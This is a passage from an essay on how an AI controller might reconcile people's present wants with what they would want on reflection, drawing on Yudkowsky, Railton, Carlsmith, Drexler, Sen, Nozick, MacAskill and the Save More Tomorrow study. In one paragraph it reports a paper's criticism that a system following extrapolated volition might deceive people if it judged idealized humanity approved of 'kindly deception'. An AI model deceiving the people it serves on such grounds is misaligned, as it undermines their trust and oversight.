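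A judge living today would bring present preferences back in as a veto. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who look at the outcome of their own extrapolation and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle. A judge who shared their tastes might have rejected a future that the Greeks would have endorsed after long reflection.

### When considered wants defer to present ones

People's extrapolated preferences might include wanting a controller to respect what they choose now. Yudkowsky expects something like this. A person's present decision, even a whim, counts for something in her volition. He thinks a good future would have a small set of background rules that people can understand, and no system that optimizes every detail of their lives. As people become wiser, their decisions should come to match their volitions, and direct voting could replace extrapolation. Arbital discusses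 someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. One reasonable way to help her is to let her choose the toppings and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

In the example of Ruth's dinner, a preference about process can remove the conflict without any new dish. On reflection, she gave cake a 3, below her threshold of 6. Suppose that, on reflection, she also wants to choose her own meals, and that this adds four points to any dinner she picks herself. Cake that she chooses now then scores 7 on her extrapolated scale and still scores 9 on her current one, so it is jointly acceptable.

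If choosing for herself is worth only two points, the cake scores 5 and the conflict remains. If the cake were poisonous, even four points for choosing would not be enough to remove the conflict. Yudkowsky sets a similar limit when he lets a future self who would "predictably shriek in horror" overrule the present decision. Deference therefore removes many small conflicts but leaves the serious ones, where the considered self would no longer defer to the present self.

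It also lets the considered self decide how much the system defers to what the person wants now. If Ruth would accept being overruled about poison but not about cake, and a system calculates that on reflection she would want it to overrule her about both, the conflict is now about who decides rather than about dinner. A more capable system could calculate more accurately what limit she would set on reflection, but Ruth might still reject that limit.

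Sometimes people already want to be overruled. Fred already wishes he hated nobody. If he asked a controller to hold him to that wish, stopping him from killing Steve would satisfy one of his current preferences and frustrate another.

### Ideal advisers

Philosophers had worked on similar ideas for decades. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists the closest ones, including John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together, and the *ideal adviser* theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton. In Railton's theory, what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. In his example, a dehydrated traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but a better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Like the conflict over the diamond, this one disappears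 once the person learns the facts.

Arbital adds a safeguard against tampering by starting the extrapolation from the person as she was beforehand. Taking a pill that makes someone approve of murder would therefore not make murder right. Likewise, a controller can't satisfy Ruth's extrapolated preferences by first changing what she would want on reflection. The extrapolation also has to exclude influences that change minds without giving reasons, such as a pattern of pixels that would hack the brain. In Arbital's account, the person's own views about what should persuade her determine which arguments are valid.

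David Sobel doubts that full information gives a single point of view from which to compare lives, because knowing what one life is like can change how another would feel. For example, an adviser who has known a hundred other ways of living can't experience Amish life as someone who has known nothing else does. The order in which the adviser learns things may therefore affect her verdict. Connie Rosati argues that anyone able to take in all this information might have to be so different from the original person that her advice would have no special authority.

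Sobel also worries that an ideal self might find the original person's life so poor that it would recommend death. A reader commenting on Arbital's page suggests giving the ideal self only the knowledge and skills that the original person could have acquired with enough time and resources. It would then see her as misinformed and know how to improve her situation. This restriction would make the two selves more alike, but the ideal self's advice could still depend on the order in which it learned things.

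The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to ideal adviser theories but thinks they can't provide a single authoritative standard. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This ideal self wants to fill the world with complex patterns of light reflected by tiny machines, for reasons Carlsmith could never understand, and insists that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or lost touch with everything he cares about.

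His example of a novel shows the same problem in a more ordinary case. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but it reliably turns altruistic readers into egoists. Readers think afterwards that it showed them a better way to live, while an altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a person's ideal self would have read the novel.

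Carlsmith considers three ways to decide what a person would want on reflection. Full information alone doesn't settle which of her conflicting wants should take priority. Her present views about how to reflect may also conflict, and if they are mistaken, the procedure won't correct them. Asking how she would want to reflect after ideal reflection is circular, and a process that brainwashed her could also make her approve of the brainwashing. He concludes that people should treat their ideal selves as advisers. In deciding which of them to trust, people partly create who they are, so there may be no fixed extrapolated ranking for a controller to discover.

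### Which of several ideal selves an option has to satisfy

Some of these differences may be small. Yudkowsky expects knowledge and clearer thinking to remove many disagreements, and he argues that goodwill adds up across people while hatreds cancel out. But one critic of his later essays on ethics pointed out that even a person's mood when hearing an argument could affect which arguments they come to trust, and so where their reflection ends. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be several stable end points, each best by its own standard.

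Several recent papers go further and question whether there is an end point to look for. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which treats Yudkowsky's proposal as a forerunner, does not assume that human flourishing leads to an end point. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) holds that people have detailed moralities particular to their own cultures, and that a single extrapolated volition of humankind is not a very useful idea. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects to treating an idealized state as a truer guide to human values than the messy preferences people express. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that if preferences have several layers, it is unclear which layer has authority.

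The number of conflicts a controller faces depends heavily on how it handles this disagreement. Suppose Ruth could become any of five equally legitimate ideal selves, depending on what she learns first. One option in 100 is excellent by her current preferences, one in 100 is excellent to each ideal self, and all six rankings are independent. The table shows how many options are excellent by her current preferences and also meet a further condition.

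| Further condition | Share of options that pass | Average number in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent to all five ideal selves | 1 in a trillion | 0.000001 |
| Excellent to at least three | About 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| Excellent to one chosen in advance | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Not in the worst tenth for any of the five | About 1 in 170 | 5,900 |

Assuming that the five selves' rankings are independent is too pessimistic, because all five started as Ruth and would agree about gravel and probably about diabetes. If they agreed completely, one option in 10,000 would meet each of the first three conditions. If they partly agree with one another and their rankings remain unrelated to Ruth's current one, the real figure for each of the stricter conditions lies between one in 10,000 and the figure under independence.

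Choosing one ideal self makes an acceptable option easier to find, but the controller then has to justify the choice. The forum writer orthonormal is willing to leave that choice partly to chance. He imagines a thousand copies of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano living comfortably together and discussing what an AI should do until a large majority agrees on a plan. Small changes to the set-up might lead to very different plans, but he thinks a plan drawn at random from many such discussions would still be pretty good. Another commenter suggests using only moderately superhuman reflection, guessing that different extrapolations stay fairly consistent at first and diverge later.

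Carlsmith's view gives some support to the last row of the table. His possible selves may never agree on what to create, but he doubts that many of them would want to maximize helium or eat as many bricks as possible. A controller could use this agreement on what to avoid to rule out disasters, even if it never found a single best outcome.

Greater capability would help with only part of this. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the problem of deciding what the target should be from the problems of finding out what people want and what effects actions will have, and of dealing with a target that changes. A more capable system could make better predictions about each of Ruth's ideal selves, but it could not determine from those predictions alone which selves count. It might also discover new ones, which would make the strictest condition in the table harder to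 meet.

### People who would not want to reflect

A person's extrapolated preferences can also match their current ones only because the extrapolation leaves out arguments they refuse to consider. Suppose Ruth's brother belongs to a strict sect, wants to live by its teachings, and believes that a good person never examines them. If the controller lets his meta-preferences decide how he reflects, it will find no conflict between his current and extrapolated preferences. If it shows him the arguments he has avoided, he might leave the sect, but the controller would have overruled his wish not to hear them.

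Armstrong's scheme builds each person's values from judgements she makes in ordinary situations and uses her meta-preferences to help resolve contradictions. Wei Dai argued that many people have "seemingly terrible" meta-preferences, and that a system that follows them could make their mistakes permanent. He would worry less if the person were a philosopher such as MacAskill. If there are moral truths that people can get wrong, he thinks avoiding a terrible outcome would take "metaphilosophical paternalism", meaning that someone would have to correct how people reason about values.

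Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to a person's ordinary preferences than to her meta-preferences. He added that he was looking for an adequate outcome because he doubts that an optimal one exists. That weighting would protect the brother from his rule only if some of his ordinary preferences conflicted with it, such as curiosity about life outside the sect.

The same difficulty arises in Yudkowsky's proposal, which extrapolates people in the way they would wish. If the system adds knowledge before asking the brother how he wants to reflect, he may abandon his rule, but if it asks him first, he never receives the knowledge. Yudkowsky says the programmers may try two different orders of evaluation if the first produces no agreement. In the brother's case, the two orders might give clear but opposite answers.

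Wei Dai sees a small hope that someone will solve *metaphilosophy*, the question of how to do philosophy well, convincingly enough that most philosophically sophisticated people recognize the solution. Agreement would then resemble the agreement most people now share on how to do mathematics and science. Without such a solution, he thinks the world would probably need to coordinate so that competition between AI developers didn't force anyone to lock in values too early. In the Forethought interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discusses whether people need a solution before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future.

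*Position* (2026) proposes a different protection, a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes could not override. Like Yudkowsky, the paper replaces revealed preferences with an ideal, but it points out that a system following his proposal would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity approved of some kindly deception. The fixed minimum would prohibit this even if people would want it on reflection. It would also leave the system fewer options, and may rule out some that suit a person both now and on reflection, perhaps including moving Fred's diamond into box A without telling him.

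## Drexler's thousandfold resources, and the wants that resources cannot meet

A helper with two diamonds could have put one in each of Fred's boxes. Fred would have got a diamond whichever box he asked for, and nobody would have needed to work out what he really wanted. The engineer Eric Drexler applies this idea to the whole world. He expects AI to automate research and production until people have perhaps a thousand times the resources they have now. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he argues that this growth would allow outcomes that almost everyone strongly prefers to the present.

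### A thousand times as much to share

Drexler starts with two parties, A and B, who each hold half of one unit of resources. If the total stays the same, A can gain only what B loses. If the total grows, both can gain, but growth is normally slow. Drexler's later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, gives 3.5% a year as the usual rate for the world economy. At that rate, the total takes about 12 years to grow by half and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold.

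Drexler measures value on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The table applies this scale to his two cases, growth of 50% and growth by a factor of 1,000. It gives A's gains in natural logarithms, measured from the half unit A started with.

| New total | A's gain from taking half | A's gain from taking 90% | What B has left if A takes 90% |
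|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.15, less than a third of what B had |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 100, or 200 times what B had |

If A takes 90% instead of half, A's gain rises by 0.59 in both rows. After growth of 50%, this more than doubles A's gain and leaves B much poorer than before the growth. After thousandfold growth, it adds less than 9% to A's gain, and B is still far richer than before. Even taking all of 1,000 units instead of half raises the value by only about 11%, from 6.2 to 6.9 on a scale where one unit is worth zero. If value rose in proportion to resources, it would double.

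A party that tries to take nearly everything also risks a fight. Suppose a failed attempt leaves A with its original half unit. After thousandfold growth, A would need a better than 92% chance of success to justify the attempt. After growth of 50%, a 41% chance would be enough. But if A valued each additional unit of resources equally, a 56% chance would be enough even after thousandfold growth. The argument therefore depends on diminishing returns as well as abundance.

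Drexler admits that the logarithmic scale is not quite right either. Most people would care much more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling a windfall of $100 million. He takes this to show that the value of a gain depends on people's circumstances when they consider it. He says his argument works only if they make a single decision that covers the whole expansion. A thousandfold increase is about 17 successive increases of 50%. If people divided the gains again at each step, they would face the temptation to grab resources each time.

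Drexler thinks the world could, with one large decision, end poverty without changing who is richer than whom. Billionaires could build starships while the poorest people had only spacecraft that reach orbit. He also notes that one person can use information without leaving less for anyone else. The harder problem is that people object to others' wealth partly because the wealthy can use it against them. He proposes defensive systems that protect their owners without threatening anyone, though he says this needs more investigation.

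Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, makes a similar point with apples. If two people each want at least one apple, two apples satisfy both, but a single apple may make conflict inevitable. He concludes that aligning an AI system with human values requires a set of outcomes that satisfies everyone, even if people disagree, and that whether one exists depends on the physical resources the system has.

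### Two sets of wants in one life

Drexler's parties are separate people, companies or states. Ruth's current and extrapolated preferences belong to one person, but she may still not have enough money to satisfy both. Perhaps she can afford either a new kitchen, which she wants now, or a long visit to her brother, which she would want on reflection. With a thousand times the money she could have both, so Drexler's argument applies here too.

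Drexler's argument works less well for time. Suppose Ruth has four free hours a day and splits them equally between television, which she wants now, and the cello, which she would want on reflection. If her AI system took over her job and the housework, she might have 14 free hours. In Drexler's model, when one side takes 90% of the total, the other is worse off unless the total grows at least fivefold. Ruth's free time would grow only three and a half times, so if television took 90% of it, the cello would get 1.4 hours instead of two. A much longer life would add hours, but she still couldn't use the same hour for both.

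A thousand cakes and a thousand salads would not resolve Ruth's conflict tonight, because she has only one body and one level of blood sugar. A medicine that made cake harmless to her might resolve it, and a more capable AI could develop that medicine even if it produced no extra food.

The two sets of wants share the benefits of one life as well as its limits. A warm house or a good night's sleep can satisfy both what Ruth wants now and what she would want on reflection, whereas A's warm house does nothing for B.

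The part of Drexler's argument about conflict doesn't apply to Ruth's present and considered wants. A has a reason to share because B can fight back. Ruth places orders based on her present wants, and if those orders use 90% of the resources, nobody retaliates, because her considered wants are only hypothetical. Any protection for her considered wants has to come from the controller's design or from rules that Ruth sets for herself.

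### Wants without a ceiling

Sarma's two apples are enough because each person wants at least one. A *satiable* want like this can be fully or almost fully met with limited resources. Other wants have no limit. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill give examples of selfish wants that might keep growing. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies as other people collect coins, or want ever more shrines to himself.

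An unlimited want is easy to combine with a satiable one. If Ruth's current wants need 10 units out of 1,000 and her considered wants can use any amount, the controller can satisfy the first and leave 99% for the second. Two unlimited wants that need different things are harder to combine. An equal split gives each half of what it could have had, whether the total is one unit or a billion. Half may be enough if Ruth's threshold is a fixed amount, but not if it is a share of what was possible.

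In Forethought's cosmic-scale version of the favourable case, most people might be content with a pleasant civilization in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible everywhere. The minority could have all the other galaxies, and each group would get almost everything it values. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) puts the number of galaxies that people could ever affect at 20 billion, so the minority would lose almost nothing by leaving the Milky Way to the majority.

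Abundance also changes what people spend on. Once people have enough food and comfort, they spend further resources on whatever they still value having more of. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the hope that people will spend them on helping others, whose needs are harder to exhaust, but find only weak support for it. The world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

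The timing of an agreement therefore matters. Many people would settle for satiable things if they bargained while they still lacked them, but if they waited until they were rich, they would bargain mainly over wants that have no limit. Growth can remove most of today's conflicts and leave those that more growth cannot ease.

### Wants for rank

In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview about his book *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines two billionaires who each want the world's largest yacht. One has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, so the first adds another 20 metres. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both, because each wants a longer yacht than the other's.

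Bostrom thinks such wants help explain why people still work so much. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would leave people with little need to work by about now. Bostrom estimates that working hours have fallen by perhaps a quarter, and says people have spent much of the extra wealth trying to outdo one another. In Drexler's world of starships and orbital spacecraft, everyone keeps the same rank, which suits those who want to stay at the top but not those who want to overtake them.

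A controller could create more things to be good at. Only 1% of people can be in the top 1% of a single ranking, but if there were 100 contests with independent results, a typical person would have a 63% chance of reaching the top 1% in at least one. With 300 contests, the chance would be 95%. This would satisfy someone who wants to excel at something, but not a billionaire who wants the largest yacht.

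Reflection might help more than resources here. Ruth wants the best garden in her street, but if she thought about it for long enough, she might care only about enjoying her own, and that extrapolated preference would be easy to satisfy. Her current preference is hard to satisfy as long as a neighbour also wants the best garden.

### Wants about how other people live

The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that wants about other people's lives can make personal freedom conflict with unanimous agreement. Suppose there is one slice of cake. Ruth's brother, who belongs to the strict sect, believes that nobody should eat sweets, but if somebody must, he would rather eat the slice and take on the sin himself than see Ruth do it. Ruth would like to eat the slice, but she would like even more to see her brother enjoy it, since he rarely enjoys anything.

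| Outcome | Ruth's ranking | Her brother's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody eats the slice | Worst | Best |
| Her brother eats it | Best | Middle |
| Ruth eats it | Middle | Worst |

Suppose a controller tries to let each person decide whether they eat the slice or nobody does. Ruth would rather eat it, so her eating it ranks above nobody eating it. Her brother would rather not, so nobody eating it ranks above his eating it. But both of them would rather he ate it than she did. Each outcome ranks below another, so whichever one the controller chooses, it either overrules someone about their own food or rejects what both prefer.

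Sen proved that any rule giving even two people control over one personal matter each leads to this for some combination of preferences. His result is awkward for Drexler, whose standard is what everyone prefers.

Baking more cake would not help, because the brother objects to Ruth eating any. If he objected only because of her diabetes, the medicine that made cake harmless might satisfy him. The two could also agree that he eats the slice and she leaves it alone. He would give up his right to refuse cake, but once Ruth had promised, he would prefer to leave the slice on the plate. A capable controller could enforce the agreement, but only by holding him to a decision he no longer wants to follow.

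On reflection, the brother might stop minding what Ruth eats. If the controller then let each of them choose their own food, the result would be acceptable under his extrapolated preferences but not his current ones. Many wants about others have this form, including the malicious ones that worried Gabriel. Drexler thinks growth would not solve the problem of people wanting power over others. Someone who wants to be obeyed needs another person to obey them, so having more of everything else would not satisfy that want.

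### The wish not to have one's life arranged

Some people want to bring about a good outcome themselves, not just receive it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experience they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. He thought people had good reason to refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. In the machine, Ruth might believe she had cooked a splendid dinner for her friends and report complete satisfaction, although there was no dinner and her friends were elsewhere.

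A controller that relied on Ruth's reports would count this as a success, even though her current preferences probably rule out the machine and her extrapolated ones may too. Bostrom is less sure about the related case of pure pleasure. He suspects that many people who look down on a life of bliss would change their minds if they tried it. But it would be hard to tell whether trying it had informed them or simply made them want more.

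Yudkowsky discusses a subtler version in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He thinks people can reasonably want not to be "optimized too hard by an outside agent", even one that is trying to help. Help might be so strong that a person's own choices no longer affect the result, or so reliable that she stops trying. A controller could pretend to be less reliable than it is, but this would fail in the same way as Nozick's machine, because she wants to steer her life, not just believe that she does.

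Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that wants someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, gives her $250 and leaves. On one view she earned 99.975% of the money, but on another she earned none of it in the sense that matters, because the AI would have given her the whole million if it had predicted that she would do nothing. The table compares this policy with an unconditional gift, assuming she earns nothing if she does nothing.

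| What the AI does | If she works | If she does nothing | Difference her work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| Predicts her earnings and makes up the total to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives her $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The larger gift interferes less with her life, because every dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer than she would otherwise be. A reader of the essay proposed a similar test, which measures how much the results would change if she acted differently. A controller can therefore help people generously and still leave them real choices.

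The difficulty returns if the AI chose the larger gift because it had worked out that Ruth would end up with exactly $1,999,750 and was aiming for that amount. The money, the gift and her work are the same as before, but the choice is objectionable on Yudkowsky's second view because the AI still picked the result. On this view, whether Ruth gets what she wants depends on how the AI makes its decisions, and she couldn't check this by looking at what it does.

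Complete withdrawal has the same weakness. A system that can predict Ruth's life in detail, and leaves because it judges that life to be good, has still selected it for her. Its withdrawal also deprives her of its medicines and new dishes. A human helper can't foresee enough to select her life in this way. More capability therefore makes this want harder to satisfy, unless the system deliberately avoids predicting how each person's life will turn out.

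Yudkowsky makes a similar proposal, in which the AI would set up stable versions of the understandable background rules he had favoured in 2004 and then stop intervening. Nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because they know there are no exceptions to gravity. He compares these rules to the legal principle that courts follow precedent even when a judge could reach a better result in a particular case, so that people can predict the law and plan around it.

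One reader doubted the rules could be simple, because the improvements people want concern complicated things like fairness and safety. Applying such rules might take something like a mind, and people would find an alien mind harder to predict than a human one. Someone replied that judges also reason in complicated ways, yet people can often predict their decisions by reasoning similarly. The same person conceded that a world run by beings smarter than humans would be less predictable than that. Another reader thought people would have to become better than the AI at steering the world, or the AI would still determine what they did.

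For Ruth, stable rules might mean a kitchen where every dish has an accurate label and the system never picks the menu. She would have real choices and could learn from them. The system would have to let her have some bad dinners, because if it always rescued her, her choices would again make no difference. It could satisfy her wish to choose but could no longer guarantee that each dinner was acceptable by her extrapolated preferences.

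People may also want their efforts to be needed, which is harder to arrange. Bostrom compares the necessities of life, such as earning the rent, to the external skeleton that holds an insect together. In what he calls a "solved world", machines could do these tasks better than people. People could still set goals that rule out the easy method, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Ruth could insist on cooking without help, which would take real effort and skill.

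Abundant resources don't give a person the pride of supporting a family. If the family would eat just as well without her, her work has become a hobby. People may also come to need their friends less. Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, mentions a friend who prefers to discuss her problems with him but knows people who would rather talk to an AI. Bostrom is optimistic that life in such a world could be wonderful, but he thinks people might have to give up or rethink some of their values to enjoy it. That life could then satisfy their future wants better than their present ones.

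### How much a very good future could miss

The obstacles so far arise because people can't all get what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future could also fall far short even if people get most of what they want. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) introduces the series their essays belong to. MacAskill often writes about the correct moral view, but says that readers who don't believe in one can substitute the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. On that reading, the essays compare what satisfies people at the time with what they would want if they had thought it through.

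The authors describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people on a restored Earth and beyond it, with almost no suffering. They then list ways it might lose most of its potential value. It might be much too small. People might treat digital minds as property, or give them so many votes that humans lose control. The inhabitants might pursue only happiness when knowledge and friendship also matter, or accept some suffering they should have prevented. They might notice none of this, and might even have designed their own wants so that they would be content.

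To show how one mistake could do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as several factors multiplied together. In their example, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034. In this model, only about 1.5% of futures score at least 0.24, half the 99.9th-percentile score.

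Multiplying the factors builds much of the conclusion into the model, because a low score on any one factor makes the total low. If factors could partly make up for one another, far more futures would score well. The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, because no factor can be negative.

The paper also gives a more systematic argument that doesn't need the multiplication. If value rises in proportion to resources, even an ideal civilization across the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible. The alternative is that value has a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe is vast, everything people do changes the total only slightly. A curve that flattens out is almost straight over such a small change, so value would still rise nearly in proportion to resources.

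A low ceiling on humanity's own contribution would make a good result easier to reach only under some ways of counting bad things. Suppose good and bad have separate ceilings, and a common-sense utopia in a single star system reaches at least half of the possible good. An equal amount of bad would do at least as much harm, so one star system's worth of bad things could spoil a civilization spread across every reachable star.

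If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, a near-best future is easy to reach. But then a million galaxies of good could cancel out a million galaxies of bad, and adding one pleasant star system could turn a worthless future into a nearly ideal one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible, and conclude that most reasonable moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.

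Their measure of value deserves some suspicion, because someone could reflect for a very long time and still refuse the gambles it implies people should take. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve, with extinction counting as zero. A guaranteed future is worth less than half if a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction would be better. They accept that, if they are right, people should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to many futures that would seem wonderful.

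Even if the argument succeeds, it mostly shows that a conflict of the best would be severe. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns against treating a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value as empty. Its joy and freedom would be real, and it could be far better than the present world. Common-sense utopia could easily meet Ruth's threshold on reflection if that threshold were a life much better than today's, but it would probably fail if the threshold were half the value of the best possible future.

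### Bargains between moral views

People might still reach a near-best future if they agreed on what to aim for, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would agree. As Alexander does for happiness, they expect views that match on ordinary lives to differ on extreme ones, and they think further reflection could widen the gap. They compare moral reflection to people walking from the same starting point in slightly different directions, who are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

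People might not act on what they would want on reflection either. Forethought suspects that many would find their idealized selves undesirably alien. Someone buying a birthday present for a partner might accept that years of ethical reflection would tell them to spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present. Explaining the arguments to them might not help, just as it would be hard to convince a Sumerian priest that online privacy matters.

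The authors put more hope in *moral trade*, an exchange that people make because each thinks it improves the world. Bob might agree to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter. In the future, a minority that cared about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat them well, if this was cheap. People with different views can also create a *hybrid good*, which both groups value. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could create beings with plenty of both. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to reduce future suffering, makes a related argument. It uses deep ecologists and animal welfarists as its example and recommends institutions that make compromise easier, such as democracy and global governance.

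Trade helps least when two groups want unlimited amounts of similar but incompatible things. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, they have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. Threats could do more harm. If Bob instead cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her what she wants. Carrying out even a few threats might destroy most of the future's value on views that give great weight to suffering. And if only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to represent the views that would have made good trades possible.

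MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments about trade moved him towards 10%, and he later settled on 5–10%. These numbers are judgements rather than model outputs, but he evidently expects bargaining to help a good deal and still leave most of the possible value unrealized.

Ruth's present and considered wants offer some of the same opportunities for compromise. Her new food was a hybrid good, and if her present wants mostly concern this month while her considered wants concern the next 30 years, each can give way where it has less at stake. Ruth's hypothetical self can't use Alice's kind of extortion. But it also can't make an offer or object to the terms, so somebody has to bargain for it, and whoever does must already know what Ruth would want on reflection.

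Moorhouse wrote in the discussion thread that his argument does not rule out some less demanding views. A person might need only her own part of the universe to be as she wants and the rest to contain nothing she finds repugnant. Others could satisfy her with few resources, so she could expect a great future by her own standards even if she had little power. He also described a disagreement that might be harder to settle, between people who want the future to stay recognizably human and people who think a great future must be radically different. He thought trade might reconcile them but wasn't sure.

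Another reader questioned whether it makes sense to aim for a near-best future at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching one to finding a small island, and they think the expedition will probably miss it. The reader would rather build institutions that reliably improve society, and accept that it may end up with a future that is very good but not near-best. MacAskill's viatopia is similar, since a society could aim for it without anyone knowing what a near-best future would be.

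## A savings plan that suited both present and long-term wishes

In 1998 a midsize American manufacturing company offered its workers a compromise between spending now and saving for old age. The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi had designed it for people who thought they should save more but kept putting it off. Their paper *Save More Tomorrow* (2001) cites a survey of people with a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account. Two-thirds said they saved too little. Of these, 35% planned to save more within a few months, but 86% of that group had changed nothing four months later.

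The employees' choices showed that they wanted, at the time, to keep their take-home pay. Their survey answers are some evidence of what they would have wanted on reflection, though nobody had asked them to reflect for long.

### Why a later sacrifice is easier to accept

Economists attribute this kind of delay to *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. A common model multiplies the value of everything after the present by a factor β, which is less than 1 and unrelated to the β in Boltzmann rationality. Suppose β is 0.5, and that saving extra money reduces a worker's enjoyment by 10 units in the month she saves it and adds 15 in retirement. She values the gain at 7.5, so she won't save this month. But she also halves future losses, so she will agree to start in three months. When the three months are up, the loss counts as 10 again and she wants to cancel.

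Thaler and Benartzi used a second bias to deal with this. People feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so giving up part of a raise hurts less than taking an equal cut in the pay they are used to, and workers have less reason to cancel.

| Decision | Cost as she weighs it | Benefit as she weighs it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save from this month's pay | 10 | 7.5 | Refuses |
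| Promise to save from her existing pay in three months | 5 | 7.5 | Agrees, but later wants to cancel |
| Promise to save from a raise due in three months | 2.5 | 7.5 | Agrees |
| Save from the raise once it arrives | 5 | 7.5 | Carries on |

The plan follows the last two rows. The employer invites workers to join well before a raise, and those who join start saving more with their first paycheck after it. Their savings rate rises with each later raise until it reaches a ceiling. They can leave at any time, but leaving requires action, so the same inertia that stopped them from saving keeps them in the plan.

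At the manufacturing company, the savings rate rose by 3 percentage points a year, while raises averaged 3.25% for hourly workers. For someone who earned $1,000 a month and saved 3.5%, take-home pay would hardly have changed, ignoring tax:

| | Pay | Saved | Take-home pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1,000 | $35 | $965 |
| After one raise | $1,033 | $67 | $965 |
| After two raises | $1,066 | $101 | $965 |
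| After three raises | $1,101 | $138 | $963 |

Going straight to the final rate of 12.5% would have cut her take-home pay to $875.

The plan also depends on people overlooking inflation, as Thaler and Benartzi knew. In a survey they cite, 62% of people thought a 7% pay cut was unfair when prices were stable, but only 22% objected to a 5% raise when prices were rising by 12%, even though that raise leaves workers almost as badly off. If prices rose by 2% a year, the $963 in the last row would buy between 4% and 5% less than the original $965. A worker who noticed this might have been less willing to join, so the plan suited some people's present wants partly because they were mistaken about their pay.

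### How many joined and stayed

The company first sent its workers to an investment consultant, and 286 of the 315 eligible workers met him. Only 79 accepted the savings rate he recommended. He offered the other 207 the new plan, and 162 (78%) joined. Four left before the second raise and another 29 before the third, which left 80% in the plan. Those who left kept the higher rate they had already reached and only stopped further increases.

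The average savings rate of workers who joined rose from 3.5% to 11.6% in 28 months. *Save More Tomorrow (TM)* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2004) reports that it reached 13.6% after 40 months, which included another pay raise. Workers who had immediately taken the consultant's advice went from 4.4% to 9.1% and then slipped to 8.7%.

Like the new food for Ruth, the plan gave most of these workers a third option that was good enough by both their present and their considered wants. They didn't want an immediate increase in their savings rate, but on reflection they didn't want to keep the old rate either. Adding the third option took some psychology and a cooperative payroll department, but no great capability.

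The figures have two weaknesses, however. Workers chose whether to join, so there was no randomly selected comparison group to show what they would have saved anyway. And the averages include only people who stayed with the company throughout.

### What is left after job changes and withdrawals

Many employers later made saving automatic. Under *automatic enrolment*, new employees contribute unless they opt out, and under *default auto-escalation*, their savings rate rises every year unless they opt out. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues estimated the long-run effects at nine American firms that introduced one or both policies between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

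They started with the gain that earlier methods would have predicted from an employee's first year, then corrected it step by step. The table shows the increase in saving as a percentage of income.

| What the estimate includes | Automatic enrolment | Auto-escalation added later | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year only, assuming 85% accept escalation | – | 1.82 | 3.50 |
| First year only, with actual acceptance | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 |
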